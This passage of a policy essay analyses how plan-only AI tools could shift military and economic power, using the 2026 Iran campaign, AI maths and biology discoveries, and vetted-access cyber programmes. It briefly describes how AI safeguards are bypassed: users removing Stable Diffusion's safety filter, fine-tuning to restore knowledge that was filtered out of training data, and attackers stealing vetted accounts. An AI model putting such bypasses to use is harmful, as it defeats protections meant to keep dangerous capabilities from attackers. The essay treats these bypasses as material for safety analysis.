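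New weapon designs are less favourable to defenders. A better drone design doesn't automatically include a way to shoot the drone down, although the defender could ask its own tool for one. In the timing example, asking helps only if the defender learns about the drone early enough.

### Target recommendations in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used AI advice so extensively that the campaign is the best recent test of this kind of output. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combined satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence, and included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Citing the Washington Post and the Guardian, The Decoder reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also recommended weapons based on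 stocks and past performance, and assessed the legal grounds for each strike.

Maven is part of a larger command system, and Claude may well have goals to some degree, so this wasn't a test of a goal-free tool. But the recommendations were information that officers could accept or reject, and a tool that only produces plans could have given them the same list.

People made the most important decisions. Political leaders chose to go to war and set its aims. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who headed the American forces in the region, said people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when. He also said AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days. Other people then had to launch the missiles and fly the aircraft.

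It is less clear how much thought went into each approval. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media about an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but later found himself repeatedly clicking "accept" with little idea of why the system had chosen each target. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many people would have shared this work, and they may have reviewed some of the targets before the war, but the pace still left little time to reconsider.

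On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. Reported deaths range from 156 to 175, most of them children. TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* cites a New York Times account of a preliminary investigation, which found that officers had used outdated intelligence to produce the coordinates. The building had been separated from a neighbouring military base in 2016, but military databases still listed it as a target. It isn't known whether AI contributed to the mistake. But even an accurate tool can still recommend the wrong building if its data are ten years old, and a faster system gives people less time to notice the error.

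Supporters of Maven have argued that it makes strikes more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for this. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the greatest danger was that nobody would check the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine had made the decision.

### Faster strikes without a decisive result

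AI advice seems to have made the campaign in Iran faster. A Georgetown University case study had already found that an American army corps using AI could direct artillery as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history, according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). Officials hoped that speed would prevent the enemy from rebuilding. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that they saw Maven's speed as a distinct advantage in combat.

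The strategic results were much less impressive. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day and had struck 13,000 targets after a month. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were using the Strait of Hormuz.

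The attackers probably weren't held back by a shortage of recommendations. They struck just over 400 targets a day on average in the first month, while Maven could process about 5,000. Processing a target isn't the same as finding one worth hitting, but the gap is so large that a system twice as fast would probably have changed little. In terms of the stage model, the Americans already did well at choosing targets, so improving that stage further couldn't do much for the war as a whole.

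Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory. The United States also had far more firepower than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, long before it had AI to choose targets.

AI advice could still shift the balance between equal opponents. If each side had 500 missile launchers, the side that found and destroyed the other's launchers in two days instead of two weeks might win before its opponent could respond. The campaign against Iran is good evidence that faster targeting doesn't guarantee a political result, but weak evidence about a short war between equals, because the United States was much stronger than Iran before the war.

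A more capable tool might also advise its owner on strategy, including whether a bombing campaign would achieve its aims. Such advice could have been more valuable in this war than another thousand targets. However, Joel Brenner of MIT doubts that AI can replace strategic judgement. In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), he argues that missing data and the way AI systems reason will always limit their predictions, so governments will still face surprises. He seems right that AI won't provide perfect foresight, particularly about a secretive government's intentions. But a commander doesn't need perfect foresight to benefit. If he correctly anticipates an opponent's next move 60% of the time, and the opponent anticipates his only 40% of the time, that difference could matter a good deal over a long campaign.

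### Whether rivals would attack the project

A state may act against a rival's AI tool before knowing whether it works. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that a race for dominance through AI puts every state in danger, because a state that lost control of its AI would put all the others at risk, and one that kept control could use it to dominate them. Rivals would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project first, by secretly degrading the AI's training or physically damaging the computers and buildings it needs.

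*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It argues that no state would dare to bid openly for a monopoly if it expected its rivals to wreck the project.

Only the danger of losing control of the system depends on it having goals. A state that proved its tool had no goals would remove that reason for rivals to sabotage it, but the danger that the state would use the tool to dominate them would remain. Rivals might even worry about this more, because a government that trusts its AI system to follow instructions can use it more freely.

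The tool's inability to act directly probably matters more to rivals than its lack of goals. An agent connected to weapons might be able to act as soon as it was ready, so rivals would have to attack the project before then. If the tool only produced plans and data, they could wait until people started to build its designs, then develop a countermeasure or sabotage the factory. They would have more time and less reason to start by attacking a data centre. The exceptions are outputs that people could use within days, such as a list of software flaws or the positions of hidden submarines.

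Rivals would also have to believe that the tool only produced plans. From outside, a data centre that trains a goal-free predictor looks much like one that trains an agent, and the owner could add scaffolding later without building anything new. Mitre warned that governments will respond to the capabilities they think a rival has as well as those it actually has. A RAND exercise in which participants had to advise the American government on AGI gives this some support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that participants who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, even though carrying it out would mean bypassing normal government procedures.

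If these beliefs are exaggerated, correcting them could prevent an unnecessary conflict. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that expects to survive a rival's head start has less reason to race or to strike first. For a plan-only tool, the same approach would include protecting data centres, repairing software quickly and keeping enough spare industrial capacity to copy or counter a new weapon.

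## How plans and data could shift economic power

Suppose our engineer's employer has the only copy of a powerful plan-only tool. The tool designs a propeller that saves fuel, the firm patents it, and aircraft makers pay extra for it. The firm spends the profits on computers and test equipment, which help the tool produce better designs the following year. Rivals without the tool lose customers, so they have less to spend on research. If this continues, the firm may gain a lead that no rival can overcome, even though the tool has no goal of making money and the firm has broken no law.

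This is the fourth premise applied to economic power. An economic lead could also matter militarily, since a country with more productive factories can build more of the weapons it needs.

### How a lead could grow

Suppose the firm's research productivity, meaning the amount of useful invention it gets from each dollar of research, grows by 15% a year, while its rival's grows by 5%. After five years the ratio between them is

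1.15⁵ ÷ 1.05⁵ = 2.011 ÷ 1.276 ≈ 1.58

The firm therefore has a 1.58-fold lead. At the same rates, the lead would grow to about 2.5-fold after ten years and tenfold after 25. Such a lead would be very bad for the rival, but it would build much more slowly than the sudden jump that Christiano thought a decisive advantage would most likely require.

The example assumes that the firm can keep growing by 15% a year. But each improvement has to fund the next one, and inventions often get harder to find once the easy ones are gone. If a 10% improvement funds one of 8%, which funds one of 6.4%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 63%. If a 10% improvement instead funds one of 12%, which funds one of 14.4%, growth accelerates. The first year looks the same in both cases, so a short period of fast growth is poor evidence that a lead will keep growing.

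The example also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the firm. If the rival could copy everything the firm knew two years earlier, the firm's lead could never exceed two years of its own growth, a factor of about 1.32. The lead would reach that limit after about three years and then stop growing, however long the firm kept the tool to itself. The time rivals need to copy an invention may therefore matter more than how good the tool is.

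### The other 80 percent

A plan-only tool speeds up the research part of a project. Suppose a new product takes ten years to reach the market, with two years of research and eight of testing, approval and factory building. If the tool made the research instantaneous, the product would still take eight years, so the whole process would be only 1.25 times as fast. A greater speedup would require shortening the other eight years of work. Profits would also take eight years to arrive, so they couldn't pay for more computers before then.

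Slow tests limit how quickly each product arrives, but a better tool can also produce designs that are more likely to pass. If one candidate in ten normally passes and the tool's designs pass twice as often, the firm can bring twice as many products to market with the same testing budget. This seems to be the best reply to the bottleneck argument, but the firm won't know its designs are better until it has tested them.

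Anthropic's first report on the use of Claude in drug development, summarised by Inc. Russia, gives some support to both sides. In a month, Claude designed about 35,000 antibody variants for Divergence Labs, a company working on food allergies. In early tests, 20 variants could pull the molecule that triggers allergic reactions off immune cells, and three did this better than the standard drug. The founder and only employee of Mithril Medicine used Claude to organise work with 11 outside laboratories and went from an idea to promising results in mice in under 18 months. But the company's trials in people can't start before late 2028.

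Claude also shortened some later stages. At the drug company Enveda, the time to check a set of manufacturing documents fell from more than 25 hours to less than three. A tool that only produces information can therefore reduce part of the other 80%, especially the paperwork, but it can't make patients respond to a drug sooner. These are Anthropic's own examples, and most of the drugs had not yet reached human trials.

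Greater output also doesn't necessarily mean greater value. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose study MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Software should be a favourable case because it has hardly any production stage. Some of the extra code may have improved existing programs, which a count of releases would miss. But code that nobody uses doesn't earn a company money to buy computers. Customers have limited time for new programs and, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, may be slow to change how they work.

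Acting on a forecast can avoid most of these obstacles. If a tool predicts that a harvest will fail, a trader with money and a broker can buy grain that afternoon. However, each purchase raises the price and so reveals part of what he knows. A small bet can earn him a great deal without being noticed, but one large enough to affect a national economy would attract attention long before he finished buying.

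### Hundreds of proofs from an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. It sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each built around one result, sometimes with several proofs.

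A proof is only information, so a plan-only tool could in principle have produced the same manuscripts. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all of them came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, all 4,000 together would have taken about as much computing as 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI's earlier attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, reportedly used a large swarm of agents and cost millions of dollars.

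The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the problems for which computers can efficiently find even approximate solutions. Mathematicians had not confirmed the main results when OpenAI published them, and checking a major proof can take years. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error, and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. A successful check makes a logical mistake very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the result is new or important.

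Press reports differ on how far outsiders have endorsed the work. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI confirmed the results, while International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. OpenAI also withheld its prompts. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that people should treat the claim about single agents as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. His objection is about how the model found the proofs, which could all be correct even if people had helped much more than OpenAI says.

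The release does show that a company can have private access to discoveries. In September OpenAI announced that its model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but it didn't say which ones. If the proofs are correct, then for several weeks OpenAI had answers that mathematicians elsewhere were still looking for. Some of the claimed results improve computer algorithms, and a company could have used a faster algorithm in secret. But OpenAI published the manuscripts under an open-source licence, so its competitors can use them too. It kept the model private, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that OpenAI gave no release date.

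It is much harder to infer anything about economic power from the manuscripts. Few companies would pay for a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, and nobody has shown that any of these results has made money. OpenAI probably gained more from the publicity. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the advisory group had already urged AI companies not to turn mathematical breakthroughs into marketing exercises.

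OpenAI also has competitors in mathematics. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have reported advances of their own. Meta said that its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians write six papers that solved five open problems, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) adds that the mathematicians used an ordinary chat window. OpenAI claims hundreds of solved problems, so it may well have been ahead.

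A company with a powerful private tool may also change how other people do research. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison (2026) quoted in September, warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first. He feared that researchers would stop sharing promising ideas. This would slow everyone's research, but it might hurt small groups most, since a company with thousands of AI agents needs other people's suggestions less.

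### The disputed enzyme

Anthropic had announced a biological discovery two weeks before the manuscripts appeared. Its scientists had about 950 Claude agents search a database of DNA sequences for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that in 21 hours the agents found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for a closer look. One came from viruses that infect bacteria and was next to a regular series of DNA repeats resembling part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

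Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with discovering the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company named the system ART. In the preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that AI agents can notice oddities that ordinary search software would miss, because people have to tell that software in advance what to look for.

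Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said a few days later that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Zimmer's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reports that Mestre first came across them in 2022, later used Claude for much of his work, and gave it drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper about the enzymes. He said his group had noticed the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement and had analysed the same 2022 experiment that Claude used as supporting evidence.

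Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system. Both accounts could be true, because Mestre hadn't published his findings. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in his research, but they can't establish whether Anthropic used any of it. Mestre told CNN he couldn't prove that Anthropic had taken his work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He thought it more likely that Anthropic's scientists had brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the company's announcement suggested.

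Anthropic posted its preprint to the biology server bioRxiv on 11 October, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). The dispute widened after Anthropic announced in November that Claude had helped to find bacterial and viral versions of vaults, hollow protein structures whose purpose is unknown. Mestre said that he had also been using Claude to develop a program for modelling such structures and found the overlap suspicious, according to a Russian news report, *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026). Anthropic again denied that his work had influenced its own.

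The vault study went further than the enzyme search, because seven of the 44 genes that Claude helped select produced vault-like structures in the laboratory. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently become an adviser to the project, said it was hard to tell how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's enormous resources, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). This distinction may not matter for economic power, since a company with both a good tool and a great deal of money could pull ahead.

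But nobody has yet shown that ART has any economic value. Anthropic doesn't know what ART does, and Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that the company's scientists have not even shown that the enzyme is active. They did find that the repeats produce small RNA molecules. A gene-editing product would need years of further work, and ART may never lead to one.

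Even so, shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement. If the announcement caused the fall, anyone who knew about it in advance could have made money by betting against those companies, whether or not ART turned out to be useful. Private knowledge of a discovery can thus be valuable before anyone has verified the discovery, although insider-trading laws may make it illegal to profit this way.

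The case also gives mixed evidence about how long a discovery can stay secret. Infobae's *Claude halló un sistema enzimático parecido a CRISPR* (2026) reports that Anthropic reran the search ten times without finding the repeats again. A competitor with the same model might therefore have to search many times to make the same discovery. But Mestre says he had already made it, and a Stanford team had independently described a comparable system. Even if Anthropic had kept its finding secret, other people could still have published or developed theirs.

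### Who owns what a tool discovers

The owner of a discovery tool can make money by selling access, taking a share of customers' earnings, or keeping the tool and developing the inventions itself. Selling access spreads the benefit most widely. Our engineer's firm would pay a subscription and keep its propeller, and competing firms could buy the same subscription.

A share of what customers earn could be worth far more to a tool's owner than subscriptions. If a tool contributed to products with total sales of $2 trillion a year, a 5% royalty would bring in $100 billion annually. But rival tools limit what the owner can charge. If our engineer could develop a propeller worth $10 million with the best tool and one worth $9 million with a free tool, her firm would be better off with the free one if the best tool cost more than $1 million. An owner with no competitors could charge much more.

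A firm that keeps the inventions has to rely on patents or trade secrets. A patent typically lasts 20 years, but the inventor has to publish how the invention works. A rival could then ask its own tool for a design that does the same job without infringing the patent. A trade secret has no time limit, but the law doesn't stop a rival from making the same discovery independently. The best choice depends on the invention. Anyone who buys a propeller can measure its shape, so secrecy would do little to protect the design, but a firm might keep its method of hardening the metal secret for decades.

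A company may also weaken its claim to a patent by saying that its AI invented something alone, because courts in the United States and Britain have ruled that an inventor named on a patent must be a person. This is less of a problem for a tool that only produces plans and data, since a person has to ask the question and will often do much of the work afterwards.

The first company to announce an AI discovery may not be the one that profits from it, because someone else may already have a claim to it. In 2023, three years before Anthropic's announcement, ReNegade Therapeutics filed a patent on several reverse transcriptases, including the ones Mestre had found in these viruses. Mestre once consulted briefly for the company. It is unclear how much future use of ART the patent would cover.

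An AI company could gain another advantage from what its customers tell it. Suppose 10,000 laboratories upload their unpublished results to the same service. If the service's owner could read or train on those results, it would know more about where research was heading than any single laboratory, even if its model were no better than its competitors' models. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had used OpenAI's models in his work on the Navier–Stokes problem, said the company might have borrowed from that work. OpenAI denied training its models on his conversations. No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic used a customer's work in this way, but the suspicion has already affected scientists' behaviour. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer who uses Anthropic's tools, told Zimmer that many people in his field were worried, and Mestre said he was moving his projects to other models.

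A scientist who distrusts the company behind an AI research tool can switch to another company's model only while good alternatives exist. If one company's tool were much better than the rest, she would have to choose between giving it up and telling a potential competitor what she was working on.

### When competition becomes a strategic risk

Most economic advantages are part of ordinary competition. A firm with a better propeller earns more for a while, its customers save fuel, and its competitors copy the design or pay to use it. Even a monopoly may have little effect on the balance of power. A company that used an AI research tool to take over the world market in kitchen tiles would be very rich, but no government would change its foreign policy to stay on good terms with the company.

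The situation would be different if the tool discovered a material that every advanced computer chip needed and that only one company knew how to make. The company, or the government that controlled it, could refuse to supply a country's chipmakers, and that country might need years to find a substitute. This would be a strategic risk in the sense used here, even if the company's profits were no larger than the tile maker's, because others couldn't offset the loss in time.

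A country could also gain power by growing faster than others. If two equal economies grow by 3% and 2% a year, the first is only about 10% larger after ten years. If the first grows by 10% a year instead, it is more than twice as large. But people would have to use the tool's designs to build power stations and factories and train workers at the same pace. The country that used the tool best might therefore gain more than the one that invented it, as with the military innovations that Mitre described.

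Competition between models makes it harder for any single company to dominate, particularly if openly available models follow closely behind the private ones. It does less to prevent a single country from dominating. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta compete fiercely, but all four are American. If their tools made American industry much more productive and foreign firms couldn't get comparable ones, the United States could pull ahead even if no American company had a monopoly.

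Antitrust law has a similar limitation. American law generally lets a company keep a monopoly that it won by making better products, and intervenes mainly when the company excludes competitors by other means. A firm that asked its tool for better inventions every year might therefore do nothing illegal. Courts and regulators can force a dominant company to share its technology, but this may take years. The American government sued AT&T's manufacturing company in 1949, and a 1956 settlement made AT&T license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, mostly free of charge. Over seven years, the firm in the growth example would go from having no lead to having a 1.89-fold lead.

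A government may also not want to weaken a company that gives it an advantage over other countries. It might make the company license its inventions to domestic competitors but forbid exports, which would restore competition at home and leave foreign firms as far behind as before. No international antitrust authority could order the company to share its inventions abroad. Other countries would have to rely on their own tools, copying, or an agreement such as the treaty Bengio suggested.

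## Restricting access to the tool, its training data and materials

A plan-only tool shifts power through the people who use it, so choosing those people carefully is one way to reduce the risk. A developer can decide who may query the tool and can leave dangerous subjects out of its training data. Governments can control the materials and equipment needed to carry out a plan. But somebody has to decide who gets past each restriction, and that could itself give a few people too much power, which is the danger the restrictions are meant to reduce.

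### When a restriction is worth its cost

In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell proposed a test for restrictions like these, using the examples of toxic molecules, fake images and fraudulent emails. They noted that societies mostly deal with misuse late, by limiting the damage or punishing the culprit, because by then people know more about what the culprit was doing. A developer who sees a question about how to break into a network often can't tell whether it came from a criminal or the network's own security team. They thought it was worth restricting a capability itself when the harm would be severe, later measures would be too weak and the restriction would prevent few good uses.

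They also gave a formula for the trade-off, which multiplies two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from good use. The second is the share of misuse that the restriction stops divided by the share of good use that it stops. Suppose a drug-design service has 10,000 good uses for every misuse, and one misuse does 2,000 times as much harm as a good use does good. The first ratio is then 0.2. If a customer check stops 80% of misuses and 2% of good uses, the second ratio is 40. The product is 8, so the harm the check prevents is eight times the benefit it blocks. If it stopped 30% of good uses instead, the product would be about 0.53, and the check would do more harm than good.

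The harm from a rare misuse is very uncertain, so the formula is more useful for comparing two checks on the same service, where the harm term cancels out, than for deciding whether to have a check at all.

For a plan-only tool, the result of the test depends on the output. A weapon design leaves time for later measures because an attacker still has to buy materials and build the weapon, while a list of software flaws leaves much less time. A restriction on propeller designs would fail the test, because nearly everyone who wants a lighter propeller is harmless and the drawing doesn't show which aircraft it is for.

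The test is harder to apply to strategic risk. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as the intentional use of AI for harmful ends, and they limit their discussion to cases that large parts of society would consider harmful. A government that asks for a better air-defence network doesn't fit this definition, even if its neighbour ends up much less secure. The two governments would also estimate the harm and benefit very differently. The framework was designed for fraudsters and attackers and is less suited to states.

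### Checking who asks

Under structured access, the model stays on the developer's computers and customers use it through a controlled service. The developer can refuse customers, record their requests and cut off their access later. None of this works once people have their own copies of the model. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, could switch off its safety filter by removing a few lines of code.

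Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* bases access restrictions on what a model can do. Developers first test whether the model could help a hostile user cause severe harm. If it could, they protect it against theft, allow only vetted users to use the dangerous abilities, and monitor its use.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommend know-your-customer checks. A virologist who proved her identity and her need could get help that a new anonymous account couldn't. If she then tried to get around the safeguards, the company could revoke her access, and the identity check would make it harder for her to return under another name.

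These checks are a real obstacle for a lone attacker because they restore some of the risk that someone will report him. They do less to stop users with respectable identities. The ministry that wants to know where people might protest would pass any such check, and so would our engineer's employer, whatever it planned to do with the propeller.

### Vetted access in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI used this approach in 2026 for models that are very good at finding flaws in software. These models can act as agents, but a company could vet the users of a plan-only tool in the same way.

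Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and expected partners to share what they learned where they could.

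Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, many of them in power, water, healthcare or communications. Each had to meet security requirements first. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

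OpenAI concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers could at first use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. Other customers got Astra with stricter limits, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that those customers included ordinary ChatGPT subscribers.

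By December both companies had standing programmes with several tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the help pages for OpenAI's Daybreak programme set out the terms.

| Tier | Who can apply | Purpose | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Finding and repairing flaws, responding to attacks | Individuals show government photo ID |
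| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks | Up to 75 users, with background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Test attacks on critical infrastructure | Up to 25 users; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work | Individuals need hardware security keys |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced test attacks and research | The newest specialised model needs separate approval |

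Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data for monitoring, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies. OpenAI forbids members to resell access or build it into products for outsiders, and a purchase doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic lets approved security firms use its model in their work for clients. The clients may not use the model directly and may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, so for them it is in effect a plan-only tool.

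The tiers can differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of requests for advanced help, such as turning several flaws into one working attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in the more exclusive Daybreak Red tier, completed 95%.

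The restricted model can share its underlying model with a version that has stricter safeguards, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* does with Fable 5.2. This makes access easy to grant and withdraw, but it also means that an employee who can change the safeguards already has access to the restricted version.

All of this describes the access rules but doesn't show that they keep out determined attackers, who could steal a member's account or take a job with a member.

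There is better evidence that restrictions hinder legitimate users. Anthropic's Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, and when Anthropic expanded its support for scientists, it kept biologists and chemists on its less capable Opus models. It later opened Mythos to vetted life scientists. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. A biologist between jobs would also have trouble qualifying for OpenAI's biology access programme, which OpenAI says requires an organisational affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission.

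### Leaving knowledge out of the tool

A user can't extract knowledge that a tool doesn't have. Developers can remove dangerous material from the data before training, as OpenAI did with violent and sexual pictures for its image generator DALL-E 2.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several fairly small models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject but did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

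Other results from 2025 are less encouraging. Anthropic found that filtering training data removed only about a third of a model's advantage over guessing on questions about weapons of mass destruction. Evo's developers had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data for their genome models, which were used to design the AI-designed phages. Black, Hanke and colleagues gave the later model Evo 2 extra training on viruses that infect people, and it regained some ability to make predictions about them.

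Filtering therefore works best against people who don't have the removed data, usually those with few resources. A state laboratory could add its own data to a stolen or openly available model. More capable models may also infer information that was filtered out. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit flaws to its general skill in coding and reasoning, so removing texts about hacking might have made little difference.

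The harm that filtering training data does to legitimate research is also easy to underestimate. *Deep Ignorance* found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks, but a vaccine researcher needs help with related ones. Urbina and his colleagues searched for poisons using knowledge of toxicity that also helps drug-design software avoid them. Without that knowledge, the software would be harder to misuse but would propose more toxic medicines. A developer could train a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one for vetted scientists, but would then rely on customer checks again.

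For most strategic uses, developers have nothing obvious to leave out of the training data. The knowledge needed to design a better propeller, speed up a factory or forecast protests is ordinary engineering, management and social science, and a tool trained without it would be of little use to anyone.

### Controls on materials, equipment and orders

People who want to carry out a physical plan still have to obtain materials. Anderljung and Hazell thought that, for new toxins, controls on obtaining materials probably mattered more than restrictions on the AI. They suggested that companies that make chemicals to order should screen the orders and cooperate with the police. If the design software ran as a controlled service, its owner could also log each output and who requested it, and investigators could compare those logs with the chemical companies' order records.

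The law is strongest for materials with an established link to weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, restricts many of their ingredients and provides for international inspections. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates export controls on nuclear materials, and the Australia Group does the same for chemical and biological materials. Both groups are arrangements among governments, not treaties. Hendrycks and colleagues credit export controls with helping to keep catastrophes from such weapons rare. That seems right, but the weapons are also difficult to make, so it is hard to tell how much the controls contributed.

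Controls are looser for the kind of drone our engineer's propeller might fit. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement among 35 countries, and its strictest controls apply to drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Many militarily useful drones are much smaller, and builders can buy many of their parts from ordinary suppliers.

The rules for synthetic DNA have been less settled. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders, but a presidential order in May 2025 instructed officials to revise or replace it. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law requiring EU suppliers to check orders and customers. Where screening is voluntary, a customer turned down by one supplier can try another. New designs also make screening harder, because software that compares orders with known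 dangerous sequences may not recognise unfamiliar ones. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft found this weakness in several suppliers' software and helped to update it. The updated software caught about 97% of the test designs most likely to work.

Material controls do little to stop a state that has its own mines and factories, and they can give power to whoever controls the supply. Tomašev and colleagues note that the supply of rare-earth elements for high-performance magnets is highly concentrated and subject to geopolitics. Electric drone motors use these magnets, so a country that dominated the supply could slow its rivals' drone projects while continuing its own.

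Hendrycks and colleagues would also treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each transfer, and chips could check their location and shut down if someone smuggled them abroad. This would limit how much a thief could use a stolen model, but it would do less to prevent the thief from getting a few good answers, since a single plan may need little computing.

Most of these controls don't apply to outputs that can be used without manufacturing anything, such as a list of software flaws or a propaganda campaign. Limiting the risk from such outputs therefore depends mainly on restricting the tool itself.

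### How long exclusivity lasts

Restricting access to a tool is much less effective once outsiders have an equally good one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that openly available models were about four months behind the best private ones. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

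These are estimates of average progress, so a particular dangerous ability could spread faster or slower. A company may also keep its best model private for months, as OpenAI did with the model that wrote the mathematical manuscripts. Comparisons between released models would then understate the company's lead.

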